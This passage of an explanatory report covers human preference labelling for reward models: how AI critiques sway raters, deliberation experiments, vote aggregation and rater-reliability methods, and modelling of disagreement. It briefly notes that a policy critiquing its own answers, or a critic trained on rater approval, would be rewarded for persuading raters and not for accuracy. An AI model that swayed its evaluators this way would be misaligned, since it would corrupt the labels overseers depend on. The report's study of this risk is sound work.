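Wu and colleagues found that the way an AI response is presented also affects how much it changes people's beliefs. They asked 304 people how strongly they believed various claims before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs but were less likely to make them change sides. Wu and colleagues also cite work by Danry and others in which misleading AI explanations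 were more persuasive than accurate ones. A developer who chooses critiques by how often raters accept them could therefore end up with worse critiques.

AI help can also make people give less weight to their own knowledge. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI saw each candidate's scores for education and experience. In the next 20, only the participants also saw a score for personality fit, which had the largest effect on whether hiring was the correct decision. The researchers told them that the AI lacked this score. Participants always decided before seeing the AI's decision, and they earned money for each correct choice.

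Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation, while others also saw a brief or extensive version of its reasoning. The table shows their final decisions.

| AI reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, person knew more | Accuracy gained from the extra score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

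People in every group relied less on the AI when they had more knowledge than it did, but those who saw its reasoning adjusted less. Shortening the reasoning made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to use their own knowledge less. This probably explains only part of the smaller gains in accuracy among people who saw the reasoning, because it also made them modestly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, which left less room for improvement in the next 20.

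Preference labels are especially vulnerable to this effect when they are meant to record the rater's own considered preference. The developer asks the rater because she knows what she wants from an answer and the AI doesn't. If an AI's argument makes her set that knowledge aside, her label becomes less informative, even if it agrees more often with other people's labels.

### Informing raters without leading them

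A developer can reduce this risk by giving raters material they can check, such as a source passage or the result of running the code, before showing them anyone's verdict. Where a critique is necessary, it can include the disputed claim and where to check it. Raters also need enough time to check, because a source they haven't read can make an answer look reliable without helping them catch errors.

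It also matters who controls the information. If the policy writes the critique of its own answer, training will reward critiques that make the answer look good. A separate critic avoids this incentive, as does Liang and colleagues' simulator, which doesn't see the conversation. But training a critic to win raters' approval would still reward it for persuading them. With only one adviser, there is no opponent to expose the adviser's mistakes, which may be why consultancy raised raters' confidence without raising their accuracy.

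Another safeguard is to ask raters to decide before they see the help. Spillner and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations alone, although people liked them less. The hiring experiment shows that deciding first isn't enough, since its participants did so in every round. But it gives the developer two labels to compare. On pairs with gold answers, she can count how many labels the help corrected and how many it made wrong.

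She can also include some deliberately wrong critiques on those pairs. Raters who use critiques well will often switch when the critique is right and rarely when it is wrong. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the two switching rates differed by 14 percentage points overall, but by only about 3 points for people new to AI who read text explanations. Judged by switching rate alone, the text explanations would have looked like the most useful kind. Before using a critic, the developer can check that it judges the answers better than the raters do, and that raters still verify its claims.

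How much help raters should get depends on what their labels are meant to measure. For correctness, the Skywork results suggest that search and AI tools are worth providing. For a rater's own preference, the developer can supply facts but leave out recommendations. For example, a rater comparing two replies about a rash could use a medical reference to check whether the advice is safe, then decide without an AI's recommendation which reply she finds more comforting.

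## Deliberation, alone and in groups

The rater comparing two replies about a rash could also deliberate, either by thinking for longer or by discussing the choice with other raters. Either can change her label for three different reasons.

Deliberation can change a label in three ways. A labeller who rereads the post about the wedding more carefully may notice that summary B leaves out the bridal party. A colleague may give her new information by pointing out that the woman in the post never said she was unsure about trying on dresses. The colleague may also change her criteria by persuading her that an inaccuracy is worse than an omission.

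Thinking carefully should make labels more accurate if the rater can understand the material. Exchanging facts should also help if the facts are true and people share those that favour each response. Deliberation can also change the rater's criteria, and so what she is aiming for. If the developer's instructions put capturing the essence of a post above accuracy, a rater who comes to disagree will match the developer's target less often. If the target is her own considered preference, no answer key can show whether her new label is better than her old one.

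Extra time can change the criteria people use to judge. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and others in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. Suppose a gym bans boots to keep mud off the floor, and someone walks in wearing new, clean boots. He has broken the rule as written but hasn't brought in any mud. Slower raters might judge him more harshly without being more accurate.

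Most of the evidence on deliberation comes from tasks other than preference labelling. None of the experiments below trained a reward model on labels that people gave after deliberating, so deliberation's effect on reward models can only be inferred.

### What raters read before they choose

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied how people read preference pairs by blurring the text and having raters reveal it by moving the mouse over it. Each of 300 crowdworkers judged ten pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, so that three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

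In 54% of trials, raters reread something. They reread the answer they later chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. When they reread anything, they usually finished on the answer they chose, which the researchers interpret as a final check. The mouse data can't show whether those raters had already decided or whether the second reading persuaded them.

They also skipped more of the rejected answer, mostly towards the end. GPT-4's reply about South Africa's president ended by suggesting a recent source, where a rater who had already decided would be most likely to miss it. But raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who agreed, so there is no sign that skipping caused the disagreements.

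Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly. They took 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, a difference of about six seconds for two answers of average length. Close pairs probably cause both hesitation and disagreement, so telling raters to hurry wouldn't make them agree. The link between rereading and agreement also doesn't show that rereading makes labels more accurate.

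One pair shows that paying attention to an answer does not guarantee a good choice. Someone asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other said that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. A rater lingered over the mayonnaise remark and still chose the answer that contained it.

Speed is a poor guide to quality too. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. Leaving out one fast rater, a professional reader, changed the results about as much as leaving out some much slower ones. This suggests her labels weren't unusual, but it doesn't show that they were right.

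Some projects deliberately limit evaluation time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) asked people evaluating legal work to try not to spend more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt they needed longer. They also had to pick a winner when neither option seemed better. Measuring how the time limit affects their judgments would require a second group with a different limit.

### Writing reasons and answering objections

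Asking people to write down their reasons may help more than just giving them time. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked crowdworkers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. Some of the rules weren't obvious. For example, working in a city didn't count as having lived there, but holding national office counted as having lived in that country.

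One group of 51 workers only gave answers. Another 116 answered, justified their answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and then decided whether to switch. On ten difficult sentences, the first group was right 59% of the time. The second group was right 66% of the time initially and 71% after deciding whether to switch.

More than half of the gain therefore appeared before workers saw any objection to the answer in question. Having to justify their answers may have made them more careful, but they may also have learned the rules from objections to earlier answers. Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out that the extra work had discouraged less careful people from doing the task.

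A bigger problem is that "yes" was the correct answer for every test sentence. The researchers had chosen difficult sentences which indicated that the person lived in the place, so anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have looked like better reasoning.

In an early version of the experiment, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Workers switched answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% after reading one by the researchers, but the share of switches that led to the right answer was not measurably different between the two.

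Drapeau and colleagues got their best result, 84% accuracy on 20 sentences, by keeping only workers who wrote complex justifications and asking for objections only when workers disagreed. Spending the same money on separate answers gave 64% with a statistical method for weighting workers and 58% with a majority vote.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the written objection with a live chat between two workers who had given different answers, using the same task and mostly the same sentences. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after the chats, compared with 6.8 points among workers who read a single written objection. The samples were small, with 38 people in the chat condition and 12 in the other. A chat took each worker 225 seconds on average, while reading an objection and reconsidering took 14. Selecting workers by the complexity of their writing had made little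 difference in *Cicero*'s pilot tests, so the benefit MicroTalk got from this selection may not carry over to other crowds.

The team also tried a word puzzle with many possible answers. In a practice example, workers had to choose which of "business", "card" and "knot" fitted the clues "suit" and "tie" but not "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. Twelve people solved 66.7% of the real puzzles alone and 98.8% after discussion. No comparison group tried the puzzles again without discussion, and people earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the right answer.

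After reading the transcripts, the researchers classified why people had changed their answers.

| Reason for the change | Sentences | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| An argument convinced them | 79% | 55% |
| They learned the rules of the task | 18% | 17% |
| They agreed on what something in the question meant | 3% | 28% |

The researchers had written the rules, so workers who learned them came closer to a fixed standard. Raters asked which answer is more helpful have much less written guidance to consult. Two of them could agree on a rule that the developer never intended and then apply it to every later pair.

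Both systems also start an argument only when workers disagree. If everyone picks the longer answer and it is wrong, nobody raises an objection.

### Groups of five in an auditorium

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger experiment at a public event in Buenos Aires, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked 5,180 people to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

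The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. Individuals' revised estimates had 31% less error than their first ones. On questions that nobody had discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%, so discussion helped more than a brief second look.

Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but further apart between groups, which made it useful to combine estimates from different groups. The average of five revised estimates, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of everyone's first estimates. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of five people who hadn't talked. The 280 groups were fewer than a third of those that could have formed, and may have been the more engaged ones.

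These were estimates of quantities, and the results may not hold for choices between two answers. If one person guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 200 metres tall and another guesses 450, their average of 325 is close to the true height of about 330. If the same two people are asked whether it is taller than 300 metres, their answers conflict. Preference labels are more like answers to the second question, and often there is no known fact to settle which is right.

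Discussion could even help. Lorenz and Neumann (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics and Collective Decisions*, describe a model by Ganser and Keuschnigg in which social influence made groups more accurate when members voted, but not when the group averaged their scores.

### When sharing evidence misleads a majority

Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, analyse a two-way choice mathematically. Suppose answer A is better than answer B because more pieces of evidence support it. Each person starts with a random selection of the evidence and votes for the side with more items in that selection. Discussion then goes in rounds:

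1. Everyone learns which answer has the majority.
2. People who voted against the majority reveal all their evidence for their own side.
3. Everyone adds the new evidence to what they have and votes again.

The discussion ends when nobody has anything new to reveal. People in the majority keep quiet because they see no mistake to correct.

In the paper's example, three people each hold three different pieces of evidence, and five of the nine pieces favor A while four favor B. Two people each have two pieces for A and one for B, so they vote for A. The third has one for A and two for B, and she reveals both of her pieces for B. These are new to the others, who now each have two pieces for A and three for B. All three vote for B and the discussion stops, although the first two never mentioned their evidence for A.

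The effect extends beyond that example. Across all possible ways of handing out the nine items, a group that votes without discussion picks A 64% of the time. After discussion, the group picks A 53% of the time, picks B 39% of the time, and ties 8% of the time.

The outcome in a very large group depends on how much each person knows at the start. Suppose there are 60 items for A and 40 for B. Together, the supporters of B will have all 40 items for B and will reveal every one. Someone who voted for A will then stick with it only if she started with more than 40 items for A. The table uses odd numbers of items, which rule out ties in the first vote.

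| Items each person starts with | First majority | After B's supporters speak | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 39 | A | B | B, unanimously |
| 41 to 63 | A | B | A, after its remaining supporters reveal their evidence |
| 69 to 79 | A | A | A |
| 81 or more | A, unanimously | No discussion | A |

The theorem does not settle 65 and 67. In every row, the first majority was right, so discussion could only keep that choice or change it to the wrong one.

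Discussion helps when the first majority is wrong and the dissenters have the evidence to correct it. In a simulation, Bauer and Haret made evidence for the correct option, A, somewhat harder to find. Most people then started out supporting B, but enough supported A to speak up and usually persuade the rest. When evidence for A was so hard to find that nobody supported it, the group had no dissenters to correct the majority.

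The same could happen with raters. If most of them prefer a confident answer that contains a false claim, one person who has checked the claim can correct the others. But if most have picked the right answer for weak reasons, someone who lists many minor complaints about it may talk them out of it. A developer could reduce this risk by asking everyone to write down the evidence for both answers before they learn how the others voted. In the large group, that would reveal all 100 items at once.

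The model is much simpler than a real conversation. Every item counts equally, and nobody rejects evidence or hides it to win.

### What discussion can cost

Pooling labels removes only the mistakes that raters make independently, and discussion can spread one person's mistake to everyone. Discussion also hides how divided the raters were. If three of five raters prefer A to B, their labels correspond to a score difference of about 0.4 under the Bradley–Terry model. If the group then talks and all five choose A, no finite difference fits the labels perfectly, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. The labels are the same whether someone found a decisive error in B or the other two raters got tired of arguing.

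Confident speakers can have too much influence on a group. Navajas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 100 students and asked how each group had reached agreement. Sharing arguments and reasoning together received the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded most confident came second, with averages between 6.0 and 6.9 depending on the question. Raters who miss factual errors in assertive chatbot answers may also miss them in an assertive colleague's argument.

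A group can also end up with a more extreme view than its members started with. According to Lorenz and Neumann's review, discussion sometimes moderates opinions and sometimes polarises them. It brings opinions closer together mostly on factual questions, and much less on questions of value. Lorenz and Neumann also cite an argument that groups whose members mostly have conflicting interests may be worse off if they deliberate.

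Developers can avoid these problems by having raters work separately. In *SIPO* (2025), a project on image generation, 12 people compared pairs of outputs without discussion, and majority votes decided the results. Developers who want discussion can have raters record a choice first, as with critiques, to preserve the original split.

### Considered judgments as the target

Some researchers want people to deliberate on questions of value because deliberation changes people's minds. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose aligning powerful AI systems with the "will of humanity". They borrow from Thomas Hobbes, who described the will as the last desire or aversion before a person acts. They define a person's will as all the preferences between possible futures that she holds after deliberating and that determine her voluntary actions. They imagine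 a table of these preferences with a row for each person, but take no position on the right way to combine the rows into a decision.

A quick label would measure this target only roughly. Its accuracy depends on how often people would choose differently after deliberating, and there is little evidence about that for preference labels. Lorenz and Neumann report that people change their opinions in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue before answering a survey, but that some of the hoped-for effects rarely appear on prominent topics.

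Labels that change after a discussion may not have changed because of it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters failed to repeat about a third of their choices after three days, without discussing them. So if a third of labels changed after a discussion, the discussion might have had no effect. A proper test needs a comparison group that judges the same pairs twice without talking. And if raters construct their preferences as they answer, a discussion may give them new material to draw on, in which case the later label doesn't reflect a preference they already held.

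Schaekermann (2018) points out that earlier work on discussion among crowdworkers focused on correctness and assumed that every disagreement could be resolved. That approach is reasonable when workers judge whether a sentence says someone lived in Botswana, but not when they judge whether a worried patient needs comfort more than detail.

Lorenz and Neumann describe a more modest goal, metaconsensus, in which people agree on what divides them but not on the answer. Two raters might agree that one reply about the rash is more informative and the other more comforting, yet choose differently. The developer could then record their shared description and keep their two choices separate.

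## Combining labels from many raters

When several raters judge the same pair separately, the standard way to combine their choices into a training label for the reward model is a majority vote. Voting can't remove errors that most raters share, and it discards minority preferences as if they were mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose five raters each pick the better answer 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are right:

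10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

Majority voting lowers accuracy on pairs where each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answer is longer and more confidently worded. A majority vote of five such raters is right 32% of the time.

Real data probably contains both pairs that raters usually judge correctly and misleading pairs that they usually get wrong. If raters are right 65% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 40% of the time on the misleading fifth, their average accuracy is still 60%.

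| Raters per pair | All pairs alike | One pair in five misleading | Misleading pairs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 78% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 0% |

In the mixed case, the correlation between two raters' successes is about 0.04. A developer could easily overlook it, and it hardly matters with five raters, but it lowers the highest accuracy that adding raters can achieve from 100% to 80%.

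Stronger correlation also limits small groups. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters, the average vote of n raters is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. At a correlation of 0.3, five raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and adding more raters never raises that number above 3.3. Raters who all read the same AI critique before choosing could easily be this correlated.

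In Stiennon and colleagues' study, individual labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time. If the researchers had always been right and the labellers' errors had been independent, the majority vote of three labellers would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time, but it did so only 77% of the time. The shortfall could come from errors the labellers shared or from the researchers' own mistakes.

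### Estimating reliability without gold answers

A vote works better if reliable raters count for more. Surprisingly, a developer can often estimate reliability without knowing any correct answers, because reliable raters agree with one another more often. If two raters with accuracies p and q make independent errors, their agreement rate satisfies

2 · agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of pairs, and each agrees with rater 3 on 58%. These rates give three equations with three unknowns, the raters' accuracies. Accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60% solve the equations, but so do 10%, 10% and 40%, so the developer also has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

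The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a general method in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preference labels. It works in a loop:

1. Guess the true preference for each pair, for instance from the majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label (A, B or tie) when the true preference is A, B or a tie. These rates form the rater's confusion matrix.
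3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each true preference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If two raters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, with no ties, the first pass over many pairs estimates their accuracies at 86% and 68%, because it compares them with the majority, which is sometimes wrong. When the two strong raters choose A and the three weak ones choose B, the majority vote is B, but the first update already gives A a probability of 78%. That probability rises to 96% as the accuracy estimates approach 90% and 60%.

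The confusion matrix can also describe a rater who calls too many ties, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The fitting loop never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

Dawid and Skene's method needs several raters to label the same pairs. A pairwise version called Crowd-BT gives each answer a score, as the Bradley–Terry model does, and gives rater k a probability q_k of reporting the choice that the scores imply:

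P_k(A over B) = q_k · σ(d) + (1 − q_k) · σ(−d)

As before, d is the score difference. If d is 1.4, a rater with q_k of 1 chooses A 80% of the time, one with 0.9 chooses it 74% of the time, and one with 0 chooses it 20% of the time, reversing the usual preference. The scores link different pairs, so two raters can be compared even if they never judged the same pair.

### Down-weighting and reversing raters

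*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) weights raters by how their votes vary together. It codes each vote as +1 or −1, calculates the covariance between every two raters, and uses the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix as the weights. The label for each pair is the sign of the weighted sum of its votes. This takes a few lines of code, but every rater has to label every pair.

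They tested it on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than the simple majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points, and helped most when raters differed widely in accuracy. Simulated robots trained on the weighted labels also moved better than those trained on majority labels when the labels came from a crowd with a gap of about four points, but there was little difference in their movement when the labels came from a crowd where the two votes were about equally accurate.

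*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) learns a trust value α_k for each rater together with the reward model. The predicted chance that rater k prefers A is σ(α_k · d), where d is A's reward minus B's. Training uses a rater's labels as given when α_k is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. Reversing the labels of a consistently wrong rater recovers information that discarding them would lose.

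As in the three-rater example, flipping the sign of every score and every trust value changes no prediction. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two directions by starting with equal trust and a reward of zero everywhere, so the majority determines the first update. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one who always leaned the wrong way, but never with one reliable rater and three who leaned the wrong way.

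Huang and colleagues tested their method on human labels. They drop pairs that are ties under the Dawid–Skene estimate and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree. For MultiPref, the estimate raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%. They then trained a Llama 3 model on the labels without a reward model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% with majority labels to 46.6% with their method.

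Part of that gain may come from dropping doubtful pairs. Removing the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, without estimating anyone's reliability, gave 45.2%. The gains varied between models, and the same change lowered a Qwen model's score on Arena-Hard from 78.2% to 77.1%.

| Method | Who must label what | What happens to unreliable raters | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chhan and colleagues | Every rater labels every pair | They get small or negative weights | Simulated raters |
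| Hosseini and colleagues | Raters can label different pairs | The model ignores or reverses their labels | Simulated raters |
| Huang and colleagues | Several raters label each pair | They count for less, and inferred ties drop out | Human labels |

### Why a correct minority can look unreliable

All three methods score raters by how well their labels fit everyone else's. They find whichever single quality best explains the labels, which may not be correctness.

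Two raters who each pick the longer answer 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. If the longer answer is correct half the time, the careful journalist, who is right 90% of the time, agrees with each of them on only 50% of pairs. The three-rater formula then estimates his accuracy at 50% and theirs at 90%.

The problem gets worse if the longer answer is usually wrong, as it was in the coding pairs that Frick and colleagues tested. If the longer answer is correct in only 30% of pairs, the journalist picks the correct answer 34% of the time, and his accuracy under the formula is also 34%. A method that reverses unreliable raters' labels would then turn his correct labels into wrong ones.

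Reversing a rater's labels is also risky when there is no correct answer. If most raters prefer detailed answers and one prefers short ones, her labels may look consistently wrong. Reversing them would record her as preferring the long answers she dislikes.

Chhan and colleagues use the weights to look for such groups instead of removing them. In one simulation, 11 raters wanted a hopping robot to move forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the two groups' weights fell on opposite sides of zero. Later the robot learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing, and their weights no longer separated them. Even when the weights clearly separate two groups, they can't show whether the smaller group is mistaken, is better informed or wants something different. For questions of fact, comparing the raters' labels with gold answers can show which group is right.

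### Seeded questions and pay

A developer can check raters by mixing pairs with gold answers into their ordinary work without telling them which pairs these are. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple model for analysing such checks, in which a rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If the gold pairs are clear enough that a careful rater always gets them right, the rater's score on them will average (1 + η)/2.

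Someone who is careful on 95% of pairs would then get 97.5% right, and someone who is careful on 80% would get 90% right. With 50 seeded pairs, a developer who flags everyone with three or more mistakes would wrongly flag 13% of the more careful raters and miss 11% of the less careful ones.

Checking raters against an expert works much less well when people reasonably disagree. If careful raters and the expert each split 70–30 in favour of the same answer, the two raters would match the expert 57.6% and 56.4% of the time. A test with similar error rates would need over 9,000 pairs to tell them apart. Liu and colleagues calculated that even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 labels per rater on three real datasets.

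They recommend repeating questions instead, because comparing a rater's two answers doesn't depend on anyone else's taste. But even careful raters don't always repeat their choices, and a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass, so repeated questions don't replace seeded ones.

Developers can tie pay to either check. Liu and colleagues compare a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the score. They measure how far each scheme falls short of what the developer could achieve by observing effort directly. With n checked labels, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n for steadily rising pay and 1/√(n log n) for the bonus. Checking four times as many labels would therefore cut the shortfall to a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the bonus. These theoretical results apply to large numbers of checks and assume that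 inattention is the only problem.

How raters are paid also affects what they try to do. Paying them for correct answers to seeded questions encourages them to check facts, while paying them for agreeing with other raters encourages them to guess what the others will choose. Under the second scheme, the journalist would earn more by choosing the longer response.

### Quality estimates for ordinary users

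Companies can't easily seed questions among a user's own requests, or ask the user to judge the same answers again. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answers more often. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins among fully attentive users, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

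½ + η · (μ − ½)

Suppose half of all users are fully attentive and pick the stronger model with probability μ = 0.7, while the other half click at random. A user who picks the stronger model in 14 of 20 comparisons then has an 84% chance of being attentive, and one who picks it in 10 of 20 has a 15% chance.

The developer has to get μ from another source, because a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or attentive only a fifth of the time with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts.

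The method may also measure users' taste instead of their attention. If the stronger model writes longer answers, a user who always clicks on the longer answer will look very attentive, while a careful user who likes short answers will look careless.

### Why raters disagree

Weighting raters by reliability makes sense if disagreement comes mostly from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined this in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. It called a pair diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

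Three of the researchers then classified the causes in 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
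| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it can do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes and interpretations, such as how much detail someone wants, influence more than 75% of disagreements. This makes it unlikely that most disagreement is simple noise, but the exact share is uncertain because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately with one another (0.59 and 0.58, corrected for chance). Even when two responses visibly differ in length, the difference may not have decided anyone's choice. Without repeated judgments from the same people, it's also impossible to tell whether two raters have different tastes or make choices that vary from day to day.

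Reward models trained on these labels didn't identify contested pairs. One model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 scores put the two answers 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. For diverging pairs the gap was 1.22, and it rose to 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Some gap is reasonable, because diverging pairs include 3–1 splits, for which a prediction of 75% would be accurate. But the gap should have been smaller on the most divided pairs.

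Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could identify these strongly contested pairs, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. Training on every individual label gave 0.44 and 0.49, so the information about which pairs were contested was lost even without a majority vote.

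Sometimes raters find several answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Malaysian raters marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. If a prompt asked for the year of independence, for example, a rater might accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 79% of the 107 prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters.

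That figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have qualified. But the study does show that recording only a single winner can leave out much of the approval that other answers received.

### What pooling does when raters want different things

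In 2023 Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether a rater wants comfort or information. They showed that when hidden context affects the labels, a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled labels ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others.

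The reason lies in the forces that labels exert on scores. Training stops when the forces on each answer balance, which happens when its predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ P(a over b), summed over every other answer b

The right-hand side is the Borda count of answer a. The left-hand side is larger for answers with higher scores, so ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count. This assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the model can give each answer any score.

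Suppose raters compare three replies to a question about a rash. A is a short reassurance, B is an explanation with some reassurance, and C is only an explanation. Sixty percent of raters want comfort and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% want information and rank them B, C, A. The Borda counts are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so B scores highest even though 60% of raters prefer A to both other replies.

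| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

B wins only because C is in the data, though it may well be a good choice, since everyone ranks it first or second. Without C, raters choose A over B by 60% to 40%, and A gets the higher score. The reward model's ranking depends on which other answers the developer happened to collect. The ranking also doesn't reflect how strongly raters feel, so a mild preference counts as much as an objection to a reply the rater would find dangerous.

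### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can train on the share of raters who chose response A, called a soft label, instead of the majority's choice. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by bringing the two responses' scores closer together. It therefore gives the same score gap to a pair that sharply divides people as to a pair nobody feels strongly about.

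Zhang and colleagues instead train a model to predict an average score and a standard deviation for each answer. They treat a score difference below 0.5 as a tie. If A's average is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 76% of raters prefer A and 2% prefer B. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 57% and 30%. This model identified strongly contested pairs better than the Bradley–Terry models, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. It was just as accurate at predicting individual choices.

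Choices between two answers can't fully determine each answer's average score and spread, because doubling every average and every spread changes no prediction. Fang and colleagues fix the scale by also asking two questions about single answers, such as whether an answer is acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose people call an answer acceptable if they score it above 0 and good if they score it above 1. If 84% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, its average is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. Fang and colleagues report better results on four datasets, though AI judges and existing reward models answered the additional questions in their experiments.

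A spread shows that people disagree about an answer, but not which combinations of answers the same person would like. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of weighted reward functions. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A above B equals the share of raters who prefer A. In the rash example, two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce all three shares exactly.

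The method works without records of who gave which label. Without them, though, many different populations could have produced the same shares, so the functions may not correspond to real groups of people. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions is enough for approximate calibration, and that its size grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. The developer must also train a policy for each function, then decide whether to show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random according to the weights.

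### One label on many pairs or several on fewer

With a fixed budget, a developer has to choose between labelling more pairs and asking more people about each pair. If the target is correctness and raters make independent errors, labelling more pairs usually gives more information. The table compares labelling five pairs once each with taking a majority vote of five raters on one pair.

| Accuracy of each rater | Five pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of five |
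|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.15 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 75% | 0.94 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 90% | 2.66 bits | 0.93 bits |

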